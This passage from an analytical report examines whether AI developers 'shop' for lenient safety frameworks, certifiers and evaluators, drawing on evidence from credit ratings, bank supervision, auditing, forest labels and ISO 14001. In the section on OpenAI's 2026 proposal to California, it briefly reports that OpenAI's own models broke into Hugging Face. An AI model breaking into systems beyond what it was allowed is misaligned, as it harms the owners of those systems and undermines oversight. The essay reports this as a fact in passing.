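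The leading developers whose certifiers are known used accredited ones. The US accreditation body ANAB accredits Schellman, which certified Anthropic and, according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, Amazon. The International Accreditation Service accredits Mastermind, which certified Microsoft. A developer can still shop for the most lenient of the accredited firms. But Amazon and Anthropic choosing the same one doesn't show that it is lenient, because AI companies also have good reasons to prefer a certifier with experience in their industry.

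Developers also choose who evaluates their models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI agrees the scope of the work with each of them. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A company looking for an easy verdict would be unlikely to choose METR, which has published comparisons of developers' safety policies that include their gaps. But an assessor that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI has adopted rules on conflicts of interest, which should reduce that pressure.

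### OpenAI's two requests to California

The clearest attempt to have one authority accept another's framework came in August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked the state to treat developers of the most capable models as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the EU code) or when they enter a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models.

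Lehane mainly argued that the EU code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering, so a second set would add cost and might contradict the first. Lehane also argued that CAISI and the EU code have the capacity for tests that a state cannot do, including ones that need sensitive information and national-security expertise. In its public summary, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of laws drawn from some 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without improving safety. It added that Chinese companies probably wouldn't obey state laws and would gain if their American rivals had to.

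The argument about duplication has some merit, because a developer that already gives the AI Office its framework and model reports gains little by repeating the work in a different format. The code is also stricter than SB 53 on outside evaluation, so a developer looking for the easier framework would not choose it.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a post on the blog nomadsvagabonds, replied that OpenAI was asking for substitution and calling it harmonisation. Harmonising rules means aligning definitions and cutting paperwork while each authority keeps its power to enforce. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would have given up that power over any company that qualified. The post also objected that the EU code is voluntary and mostly leaves publication optional, whereas SB 53 would require companies to publish their safety protocols. CAISI's agreements are narrower still, since they focus on national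 security and need not produce public results. Several of the post's quotations differ from the wording of Lehane's letter, but these objections also apply to the actual text.

The AI Act's duties are binding and the Commission can now enforce them, so calling the code voluntary understates what a signatory faces. The better objection is that a company can sign the code without following it. Under the wording of OpenAI's letter, California would have had to treat a company as compliant even if it had signed in January and then missed every deadline in the code. The state would have depended on the EU to find the failure, and the Commission could not fine model providers until a year after the letter. Lehane didn't say whether signing a single chapter, as xAI did, would count.

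Because the proposal said "or", a developer unwilling to sign the EU code could have qualified through a federal testing agreement alone, although such an agreement might cover a fraction of what the code requires. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic, among 16 leading AI companies, had such agreements. The request for the EU code to count fits a wish to avoid repeating work, but the request for a testing agreement to count on its own is harder to explain that way and most resembles standard shopping.

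California did not accept the proposal. SB 53 lets companies substitute only federal rules, only for incident reporting, and only if those rules are at least as strict as the state's.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team proposed that SB 53 should require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025. Between the lobbying and the proposal, OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, and it had begun paying for the safeguards it now wanted to make compulsory.

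A company that always wanted the least demanding rules would not have made this request. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, suggested another motive in comments to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Stricter rules could become a "moat" around OpenAI, he said, because a large company can absorb the cost of staff and technology for monitoring, while a newcomer may not have the money. He added that the rules might still be necessary.

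The request would do little to keep out newcomers at first, because SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most of them unless legislators lowered it or copied the rule elsewhere. It could still burden OpenAI's large rivals, but it would also stop them from undercutting OpenAI on safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards and common methods of reporting incidents. If OpenAI wants uniform rules that also bind its competitors, that would explain this call, the August request and much of the 2025 letter.

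### Do companies keep their commitments?

Choosing a strict framework achieves little if a company then ignores it. The most detailed test of compliance covers eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion.

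The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. All of them could truthfully say that they had signed the White House commitments, so a customer could learn almost nothing from that claim alone about how a company had scored.

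The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored above 67%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the other results. With eleven scores of zero and five of at most 67%, the average can't exceed 21%. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated content, but many companies earned those points because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

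These scores measure published evidence, not conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. In other cases the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

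Seven of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI) later signed the whole EU code. They averaged 68% on the White House commitments, compared with 40% for the other nine. This fits the view that frameworks are complements, with the same companies doing more under each of them. It also fits standard shopping, if companies with weaker practices avoid the strict framework. But some of the nine, such as Palantir, mostly don't develop general-purpose models and had little reason to sign. Meta, also among the nine, scored as high as Amazon and higher than IBM and Cohere.

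The Seoul commitments of 2024 are a simpler test. Twenty companies eventually signed, promising to publish a safety policy and set thresholds for intolerable risk. Only nine of the 12 policies METR compared in 2025 had capability thresholds, so fewer than half of the signatories had visibly kept both promises. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic's decision to give up its unilateral pause is hard to reconcile with that promise.

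The law now covers part of what these pledges did. California requires large developers to describe how they protect their models from theft, where companies did worst in the White House study. In the EU, the Commission has begun to question signatories of the code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed in response.

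Asking questions does not verify the answers. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. A month earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. Until the AI Office checks such claims, a company's signature is evidence of which framework it chose but only weak evidence that the company follows it.

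### Missing data

Certifiers keep refusals private, so outsiders can't tell how many developers failed an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, abandoned one or moved to a different certifier. Six certificates from six attempts would be much better evidence of good management than six from twelve attempts. Similarly, developers needn't reveal which model evaluators they approached and turned down.

Press releases rarely give a certificate's exact scope, and companies don't have to publish the statement of applicability, which shows which controls they left out. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether two certified developers met similar requirements.

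Evidence about companies' reasons is the scarcest. Meta publicly explained its refusal to sign the EU code, but other non-signatories may never have considered signing, or may have concluded that they would fail to meet its requirements. The order of events would help distinguish these cases. If a developer declined the code, then obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and cited it when regulators or journalists asked about dangerous capabilities, it would meet every part of the definition of standard shopping. Researchers could look for that sequence among Meta and the Chinese developers.

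It is also unclear whether commitments change what companies do. A developer that pledges to do what it already does can keep the pledge without changing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for example six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway.

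## What happened when financial firms could choose their rater or supervisor?

Researchers have much of the data on bonds, banks and company accounts that they lack on AI developers. When a bond defaults or a bank fails, databases show who had vouched for it. Economists have used these records to distinguish two ways that choosing an assessor can produce flattering results. In rating shopping, assessors keep to their standards, but the applicant publishes only the verdicts it likes. In rating catering, assessors relax their standards to win the applicant's business. Publishing every verdict would expose shopping but not catering.

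### A third agency enters the bond market

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) have long dominated the rating of American bonds. Investors once paid for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the bonds' issuers instead, around the time that cheap photocopying made it hard to stop buyers from sharing the ratings (Becker and Milbourn, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, 2011). Regulation then added to demand, because many pension funds, insurers and banks face rules that depend on the ratings of the bonds they hold.

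Legislators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave in industries where Fitch had a large share with those they gave where its share was small.

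The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five was rated one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time, the effect fell to one firm in nine, and for individual bonds it was about one in 17. Ratings also predicted default less well where Fitch's share was larger. In one version of the test, firms with low (speculative) ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with high (investment-grade) ratings when Fitch's share was small, but 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

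This is evidence of lowered standards. Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't suppress a rating from either. Becker and Milbourn also considered whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default was hard to predict. If so, accounting figures should also have predicted default poorly in those industries, but they didn't. Their explanation is that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits, and has less reason to do so when a rival will take some of those profits.

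Other economists dispute the finding. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) repeated the analysis with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. In other markets, new competitors have not always pushed standards down. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurers' ratings in which S&P's arrival alongside a single incumbent improved the ratings. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

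### Mortgage securities and the AAA grade

Issuers can choose their rater more easily in structured finance, where a bank pools loans and sells slices of the pool, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. Rating agencies depend on the issuer for information about the pool, so an issuer can prevent an agency from rating the tranches by withholding that information. Many of these pools contained home loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is one such product, often built from tranches of other pools.

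Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for signs that issuers had sought several ratings and kept only the best, using about 30,000 tranches that went into CDOs. If issuers had done this, tranches with a single rating should have fared worse than others, and they did. By January 2008, a tranche with one rating was 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded than a similar tranche with more ratings. Among tranches first rated AAA, the gap was 13.8 points.

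These gaps appear only after adjusting for the year and the type of security. In the raw figures, 13% of single-rated tranches were downgraded, compared with 16% of those with two ratings and 22% of those with three. Single ratings were also too rare to explain the crash. Applying the 6.1-point gap to the roughly 1,860 single-rated tranches gives about 113 extra downgrades, out of more than 4,900 downgrades in the sample.

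Benmelech and Dlugosz identify faulty models as another main cause, because the agencies underestimated how many loans could default together. Shopping can make such an error worse by sending business to the agency that makes it. S&P's model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which made high ratings easier to obtain. After revising its criteria in December 2005, S&P put tranches from 18 deals under review, and it was the only agency that had rated 14 of those deals.

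Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied 2,790 finished CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and got the opposite result on single ratings. The AAA tranches were worth $1.8 trillion, and both Moody's and S&P had rated about 85% of them by value. If the agencies had judged independently and issuers had discarded unfavorable ratings, deals that satisfied both agencies should have been safer. Investors seem to have believed this, since they accepted a yield 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points lower for these deals. That saved the issuer about $1.5 million on an average deal, more than three times the usual fee for a rating.

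Yet the odds of an event of default (a breach of conditions set out in a deal's prospectus) were only 0.28 to 0.37 times as high for deals with one rating as for deals with two. S&P later downgraded the deals it had rated alone less often than those it shared with Moody's, but there was no such difference for Moody's.

For 716 of the deals, Griffin and colleagues also obtained the assumptions that each agency used. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30% on average for the same deal, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57%. Even so, in the wider sample they agreed on the AAA grade for 96% of the money they both rated. The agencies closed the gap with adjustments made outside their models. When Moody's model allowed 10% more of a deal to be AAA than S&P's did, S&P raised its figure by about 7%. In the opposite case, Moody's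 raised its figure by 3.5%.

Larger adjustments to the result of an agency's model predicted more downgrades. If the agencies had made these adjustments for good reasons, such as information that their models left out, the adjusted deals should have held up well. Each agency also later cut its ratings furthest on the deals whose collateral it had originally thought riskier than its rival had. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the agencies were catering to issuers.

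Rating agencies can cater to issuers even when no issuer visibly switches, because the threat to switch is enough. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly doubtful deal, and that the banker then went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings. Before the 2010 reforms, an issuer could also pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep an unwanted rating secret.

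Differences in the data may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Benmelech and Dlugosz followed the assets inside CDOs and stopped before the worst downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until June 2010. When Griffin and colleagues restricted their sample to CDOs made from the same kind of assets, their results didn't change. But deals rated by only one agency made up just 11% of their sample and may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't capture.

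Selection also occurs in corporate bonds, where issuers can't suppress ratings from the two largest agencies. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how favourably each agency tended to rate each company. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to favour the company, especially if they had only one rating, and issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. Bonds with flattering ratings were later downgraded and defaulted more often. But investors had demanded higher yields on them from the start, so the issuers gained less than their ratings suggested. Bond buyers could discount a biased rating because they had money at stake and a long record to study. CDO buyers also had money at stake, but they paid extra for a second rating that turned out to be worthless.

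### Two examiners, one bank

A bank's supervisor has more power than a rating agency because it can order changes. An American bank chooses its supervisor when it chooses its charter, or licence. Banks with national charters answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Those with state charters answer to their state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. If risky banks choose lenient supervisors, a simple comparison of banks under different supervisors can't separate the effect of the supervisor from the effect of the bank.

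From the mid-1990s, under a rule meant to cut red tape, state and federal examiners took turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The banks had no say in who came next, so researchers could compare the two sets of examiners without the banks' choices skewing the results. Both used the same scale, called CAMELS, which runs from 1 (best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings they gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

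Federal examiners issued 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which marks a bank as a real concern. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades. The average rating therefore fell and then partly recovered. At the first federal examination, a net 7% of banks went down a grade, and at the next state examination, a net 5% went back up. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital, and their profits fell.

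Leniency seems to have been costly. States with a wider gap between the two sets of examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay government aid after the financial crisis. State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and where their departments lacked money and staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

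The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, objected to an early draft. CSBS (2012) argued that state and federal examiners confer before they settle a rating, that supervisors can change ratings between examinations, and that a harsher rating isn't always the right one. Conferring should make the measured gap smaller, so it can't account for it. The last point is stronger, because a local examiner may know that a bank's troubles will pass. But a wide gap at a bank also predicted its later distress, which would be surprising if federal examiners had only been too severe.

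These banks could not shop for an examiner, because examiners were assigned by rotation. But the same rulebook produced different verdicts depending on who applied it, so a bank free to choose its examiner would have had something to gain. Certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 also apply a single text that leaves much to judgement, but nobody appears to have compared their verdicts on the same developer.

### Banks that changed supervisor

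Banks can choose their supervisor by changing their charter, and many have innocent reasons to do so. Agarwal and colleagues note that small banks tend to prefer state charters because the fees are lower and applications simpler, while banks that want branches in several states tend to prefer national ones. Richard Rosen studied switches in the 1980s and 1990s and concluded that many were benign. Banks tended to earn more after switching, without a clear increase in risk, which fits the idea that they had moved to a supervisor better suited to their business.

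Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that supervisors rated newly arrived banks better than similar banks they already supervised, and that the newcomers failed more often than other banks with the same rating. It looks like supervisors were giving lenient ratings to attract banks, since each new arrival gave them another bank to oversee and often brought in fees.

The clearest evidence of a motive for switching supervisors comes from Countrywide Financial, a very large mortgage lender. In 2007 the Comptroller's office was examining its property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve had criticised option ARMs, mortgages that let the borrower pay so little at first that the debt grows. Countrywide then became a thrift, or savings institution, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Agarwal and colleagues, citing the Financial Crisis Inquiry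 Commission, attribute the switch to that pressure. The switch can't have caused most of Countrywide's losses, because the company had already made many of its bad loans. Bank of America bought the struggling lender in 2008.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) got most of its funding from fees paid by the institutions it supervised. A Senate investigation found that one of them, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the OTS, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took over supervision of federal thrifts in July 2011.

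### Changing the auditor

Companies hire the auditors who check their accounts, and an unfavourable opinion can frighten lenders and shareholders. Early research found that companies often changed auditors after a bad opinion but seldom got a better one from the new auditor, which seemed to show that "opinion shopping" fails.

Clive Lennox argued in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000) that researchers should have compared the opinions companies received after switching auditors with those they would have received had they stayed. For example, 100 troubled companies might receive 90 unfavourable opinions if they kept their auditors but only 75 if they all switched. An observer who saw 75 of them receive another unfavourable opinion after switching would conclude that switching rarely works, although it had helped 15 companies avoid one.

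Lennox used data on British listed companies to predict which audit opinion each would have received had it made the opposite choice about switching auditors. Both the companies that switched and those that stayed would have received unfavourable opinions more often had they done the opposite, so Lennox concluded that companies shop successfully for opinions. The result depends on how well the model predicts opinions that no auditor gave. It also can't show whether the more favourable auditor sincerely saw less risk or wanted the client's business.

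After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It gave the power to hire a listed company's auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of managers, and it created a public board to inspect audit firms. Listed companies must also disclose when they change auditor and whether they had disagreed with the former one. Nathan Newton and colleagues reported in 2016 that, despite these rules, American companies still shopped successfully for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly in cities where many audit firms compete.

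### Repairs to the rating market

Reformers first tried to stop issuers from hiding refusals. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the three large rating agencies had to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities even if the issuer then chose another agency, and to disclose which deals they had reviewed. This weakened the agencies' incentive to give favorable ratings and revealed some refusals, but the agreement was temporary. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, also began requiring issuers of structured products to share their data with agencies they hadn't hired so that those agencies could publish their own ratings, but few have done so.

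Since 2013, EU law has required issuers of structured products to buy two ratings, a rule that prevents rating inflation in Bolton and colleagues' model. But issuers choose which two agencies to hire, so a strict agency can still lose business to a third.

Governments also made inflated ratings more expensive for the agencies. The US government sued S&P for fraud in February 2013 over its ratings of mortgage securities, according to White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*. S&P settled that case and related state lawsuits for $1.375 billion in 2015. Congress had also asked the SEC to study a system in which someone other than the issuer picks the agency. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but did not adopt such a system, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

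Ratings have improved in some markets. deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that corporate ratings ranked bonds by risk significantly better after the crisis. But the agencies' corporate departments are separate from those that rated mortgage securities and have different incentives, so this doesn't show that mortgage ratings, the worst part of the market, have improved. The study of government debt found that tighter regulation of the agencies weakened their tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

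Congress and the regulators restricted banks' ability to avoid enforcement by switching supervisors. In 2009 the federal supervisors announced that they would not consider a change of charter meant to avoid pending enforcement. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred a bank under a serious enforcement order from switching unless its current supervisor accepts a plan for dealing with the problem, but healthy banks may still switch.

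Closing the OTS seems to have done what reformers hoped. João Granja and Christian Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that the thrifts faced stricter supervision under their new regulator and increased their lending to small businesses by about 10%, although critics of strict supervision had feared that it would restrict credit.

### How AI frameworks compare

| What an outsider assesses | Who pays the assessor | Who sees an unfavourable result | What exposes an error |
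|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | The issuer, though the two largest agencies rate almost all bonds anyway | Investors, sometimes only after the sale | Defaults, over many years |
| CDOs before 2010 | The issuer | The issuer and the agency | Defaults, within a few years |
| Banks | Often the bank, through fees | The bank and its supervisors | Failures, and a second examiner's verdict |
| Company accounts | The company | Shareholders, if the auditor issues the opinion | Bankruptcies and corrected accounts |
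| AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) | The developer | The developer and the certifier | Later audits, and incidents that someone traces to bad management |
| AI models with systemic risk (EU code) | The developer pays any outside evaluator; the EU funds the AI Office | The AI Office | Tests, incident reports, or a disaster |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the framework whose payment arrangement is closest to that of credit ratings. A certifier normally charges for the audit whether or not the client passes, so it has no direct reward for a pass, but it still wants the client to renew. The client's size also matters. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes research that linked the revenue Moody's earned from different kinds of bonds to how well equally rated bonds performed. If a few AI developers supplied much of a certifier's income, the certifier would depend on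 them as the OTS depended on Washington Mutual's fees.

The EU arrangement avoids part of this problem. The AI Office doesn't depend on fees from the developers it supervises, and a developer can't switch to another EU supervisor for its general-purpose models. The office still supervises Meta, which declined to sign the code, whereas Countrywide left the Comptroller's oversight by changing its charter.

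Refusals are harder to see in AI than in any of these markets today. Investors can find an unsolicited rating of a corporate bond, and listed companies must announce a change of auditor. AI developers do not have to announce a change of certifier or evaluator.

Errors also take much longer to come to light with AI. Becker and Milbourn could test ratings because about 190 of their nearly 19,000 yearly records concerned a firm that defaulted within the next three years. Severe AI accidents are too rare for a test like that. Suppose each developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under a strict framework and a 1% chance under a lenient one. Ten developers all follow the same framework for five years, and an observer starts out thinking it is equally likely to be strict or lenient. The chance of no catastrophe is 95% if the framework is strict and 60% if it is lenient. After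 five years without a catastrophe, the observer will think the chance that the framework is lenient has fallen from 50% to 39%, even if it is lenient.

Smaller failures give faster feedback. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had underestimated a model, and the company tightened its controls within weeks. Biased hiring tools and faulty chatbots also harm enough people that researchers can count the cases. But if a framework is lax about biological weapons or loss of control, the first clear evidence of that could be a disaster it was meant to prevent.

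## What happened when producers could choose their label, certifier or flag?

Credit ratings and bank charters matter partly because laws refer to them. Most AI frameworks are more like the private standards that timber companies, coffee roasters and factories can adopt or ignore. These standards have multiplied since the early 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *The Landscape of Certification Schemes* (2010). Shipping is different because every ship needs a flag, though its owner can choose among many countries' flags.

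### Rival labels for forests

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Leading environmental groups then turned to certification labels, hoping these would do more for sustainable forestry (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). The best known label belongs to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups, timber traders and others founded in 1993. Outside certifiers check forests against the FSC's rules on logging, wildlife, workers and indigenous peoples' rights. Environmental, social and business members have equal voting power, so timber companies can't write the rules alone.

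Many timber companies and landowners preferred their own rules. The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994, and at first its members reported on themselves. In 1999 European forest owners set up the scheme now called PEFC, which endorses national standards. Owners who found the FSC's rules too demanding could then get a different credential, as in Fischer and Lyon's model of rival labels.

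Cashore, Auld and Newsom compared five countries and regions in their 2004 book *Governing Through Markets*. They found that companies that depended on foreign buyers who wanted FSC-certified wood were more likely to accept the FSC. Small private landowners mostly supported the rival schemes.

SFI then tightened its rules. It introduced outside audits, which were optional at first, and moved control from the trade association to a separate board. Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that such changes came about because campaigners publicly compared the two schemes, and SFI's sponsors had to answer for the points on which theirs was weaker. The FSC also moved towards its rivals in the late 1990s, when it began to allow its label on products made only partly from certified wood. It had a practical reason, since paper mills mix pulp from many forests, but the label no longer guaranteed that all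 the wood in a product was certified.

Some buyers rewarded the stricter label. Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood after a campaign against the company. For years LEED, a rating system for green buildings, gave its certified-wood credit only for FSC wood. In 2016 LEED's sponsor added a route that also accepted SFI wood, which reduced the FSC's advantage.

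None of this shows that forests benefited. An owner who already meets the rules can get a certificate without changing anything, so researchers have to compare certified forests with similar uncertified ones. Allen Blackman and colleagues did this in Mexico and couldn't detect any effect of FSC certification on deforestation. Daniela Miteva and colleagues found less deforestation near certified logging concessions in Indonesia. Most certified forest is in Europe and North America, while most deforestation is in the tropics, so stricter rules may have had little effect where forests were most at risk.

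The forestry case suggests that a lax framework can tighten if somebody publishes comparisons and large buyers act on them. METR and SaferAI already publish comparisons of AI developers' policies. But an AI developer's customers can't switch as easily as a retailer that stocks wood from hundreds of suppliers, because only a few companies make the most capable models. And while pressure on SFI tightened the rules for all its members, each AI developer writes its own policy, so pressure on one developer doesn't automatically tighten the others' policies.

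### Coffee labels with a common core

Coffee has more labels than forestry, and the coffee labels differ mainly in purpose. Organic certification bans synthetic pesticides, Fairtrade guarantees farmers' cooperatives a minimum price, and the Smithsonian's Bird Friendly label requires shade trees where birds can live.

*The Emergence of a Standards Market*, a 2012 case study of the coffee industry by Reinecke, Manning and Von Hagen, examined why so many standards coexist even as they grow more alike. It found that the schemes converge on the "rules of the game", which makes them credible, while each keeps some distinctive requirements that give buyers a reason to choose it. As a result, no single standard has taken over, and sponsors can go on creating new ones.

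AI frameworks also share a common method but differ in coverage, so they too may keep borrowing from one another without merging. But Reinecke and colleagues studied the organisations that write standards, so their work doesn't show whether farms with easier labels treated workers or land worse.

Large buyers have since relied more on their own standards. *The Rise of Buyer-Driven Sustainability Governance*, a 2017 paper, found that company-owned standards and direct projects with farmers were emerging as alternatives to third-party certification. It attributes this to buyers' power over the coffee chain and their tendency to treat sustainability as supply-chain management. Starbucks, for example, has had its own coffee-buying standard since 2004.

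This suggests that a few dominant companies may abandon shared labels once they can set their own terms. But Starbucks applies its standard to its suppliers and gains if they are reliable. An AI developer's safety policy applies to the developer itself, so the developer has a stronger reason than Starbucks to make its standard lenient.

### ISO 14001, the closest relative of the AI standard

ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management, as ISO/IEC 42001 is for AI management. Under it, an organisation sets an environmental policy, assigns responsibilities, plans corrections and audits itself, and it can hire a certifier to confirm this. The standard sets no limit on pollution. ISO published it in 1996 and a new edition in 2026, and counts more than 670,000 certified organisations, according to Quality Digest (2026).

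The strongest early evidence in favour of ISO 14001 came from Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). They studied 3,709 American industrial facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which held ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. For each facility, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as breaking the law. They estimated that certification cut that share by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

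The plain averages are much closer. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of four days a year. Even that is doubtful, because Potoski and Prakash also give 11.4% as the average for all the facilities together, which can't be right if nearly all of them were uncertified and averaged 12.5%.

The estimate is larger than the plain difference because the statistical model corrects for which facilities chose to join. It uses facilities' size, past compliance, inspections, emissions and location to predict which would seek a certificate, then estimates how the certified ones would have behaved without one. Adding the estimated effect to their actual record implies that they would have broken the law about 19% of the time. To estimate this unobserved behaviour, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's emissions affected its compliance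 only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. They justified this by arguing that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not quantities of pollution. The result held without this assumption, but it then depended on the model's assumptions about the distribution of unmeasured factors.

In the same study, facilities that had always obeyed the law in 1995 and 1996 had about a 1% chance of certification, as did those that had always broken it. Facilities that had broken it about half the time had a 1.8% chance. The worst offenders therefore weren't especially likely to seek a certificate as cover. They had reason to stay away, since an audit could reveal violations, and setting up and auditing a system cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

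Aravind and Christmann (2011) examined how facilities with the same ISO 14001 certificate behaved after certification. Some had invested little in running and updating their systems. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that the environmental performance of these weak implementers did not differ significantly from that of organisations without ISO 14001. Facilities that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones.

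The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. A facility counted as breaking the law in the first study if it missed a procedural requirement of its permit. A management system is well suited to preventing missed paperwork, but reducing pollution may require new equipment. Results from Mexico are less favourable even on legal compliance. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely than others to get certified, but once certified, they were fined as often as similar uncertified plants.

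More recent studies are positive on average. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) associates wider adoption of ISO 14001 with lower energy intensity and greenhouse-gas emissions. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reports preliminary research from the Standards Council of Canada that associates 1% more certificates with 0.14% lower emissions per unit of GDP. But countries with many certificates may have cleaner industries or stricter laws for other reasons, and standards bodies have an interest in the result.

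ISO/IEC 42001 might similarly help a developer meet the record-keeping and reporting duties of the EU AI Act. It is less likely to make a model safer if the developer treats the certificate as the goal. Potoski and Prakash also said they were not claiming ISO 14001 would work under weaker law, and many AI harms have no equivalent of clean-air regulation. An outsider can't tell from averages over thousands of factories which of half a dozen AI developers is implementing a standard poorly, and would have to examine each developer's records.

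### A chemical industry code without sanctions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body for chemical companies, created Responsible Care in 1989. Several disasters had hurt public opinion of the industry, above all the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes.

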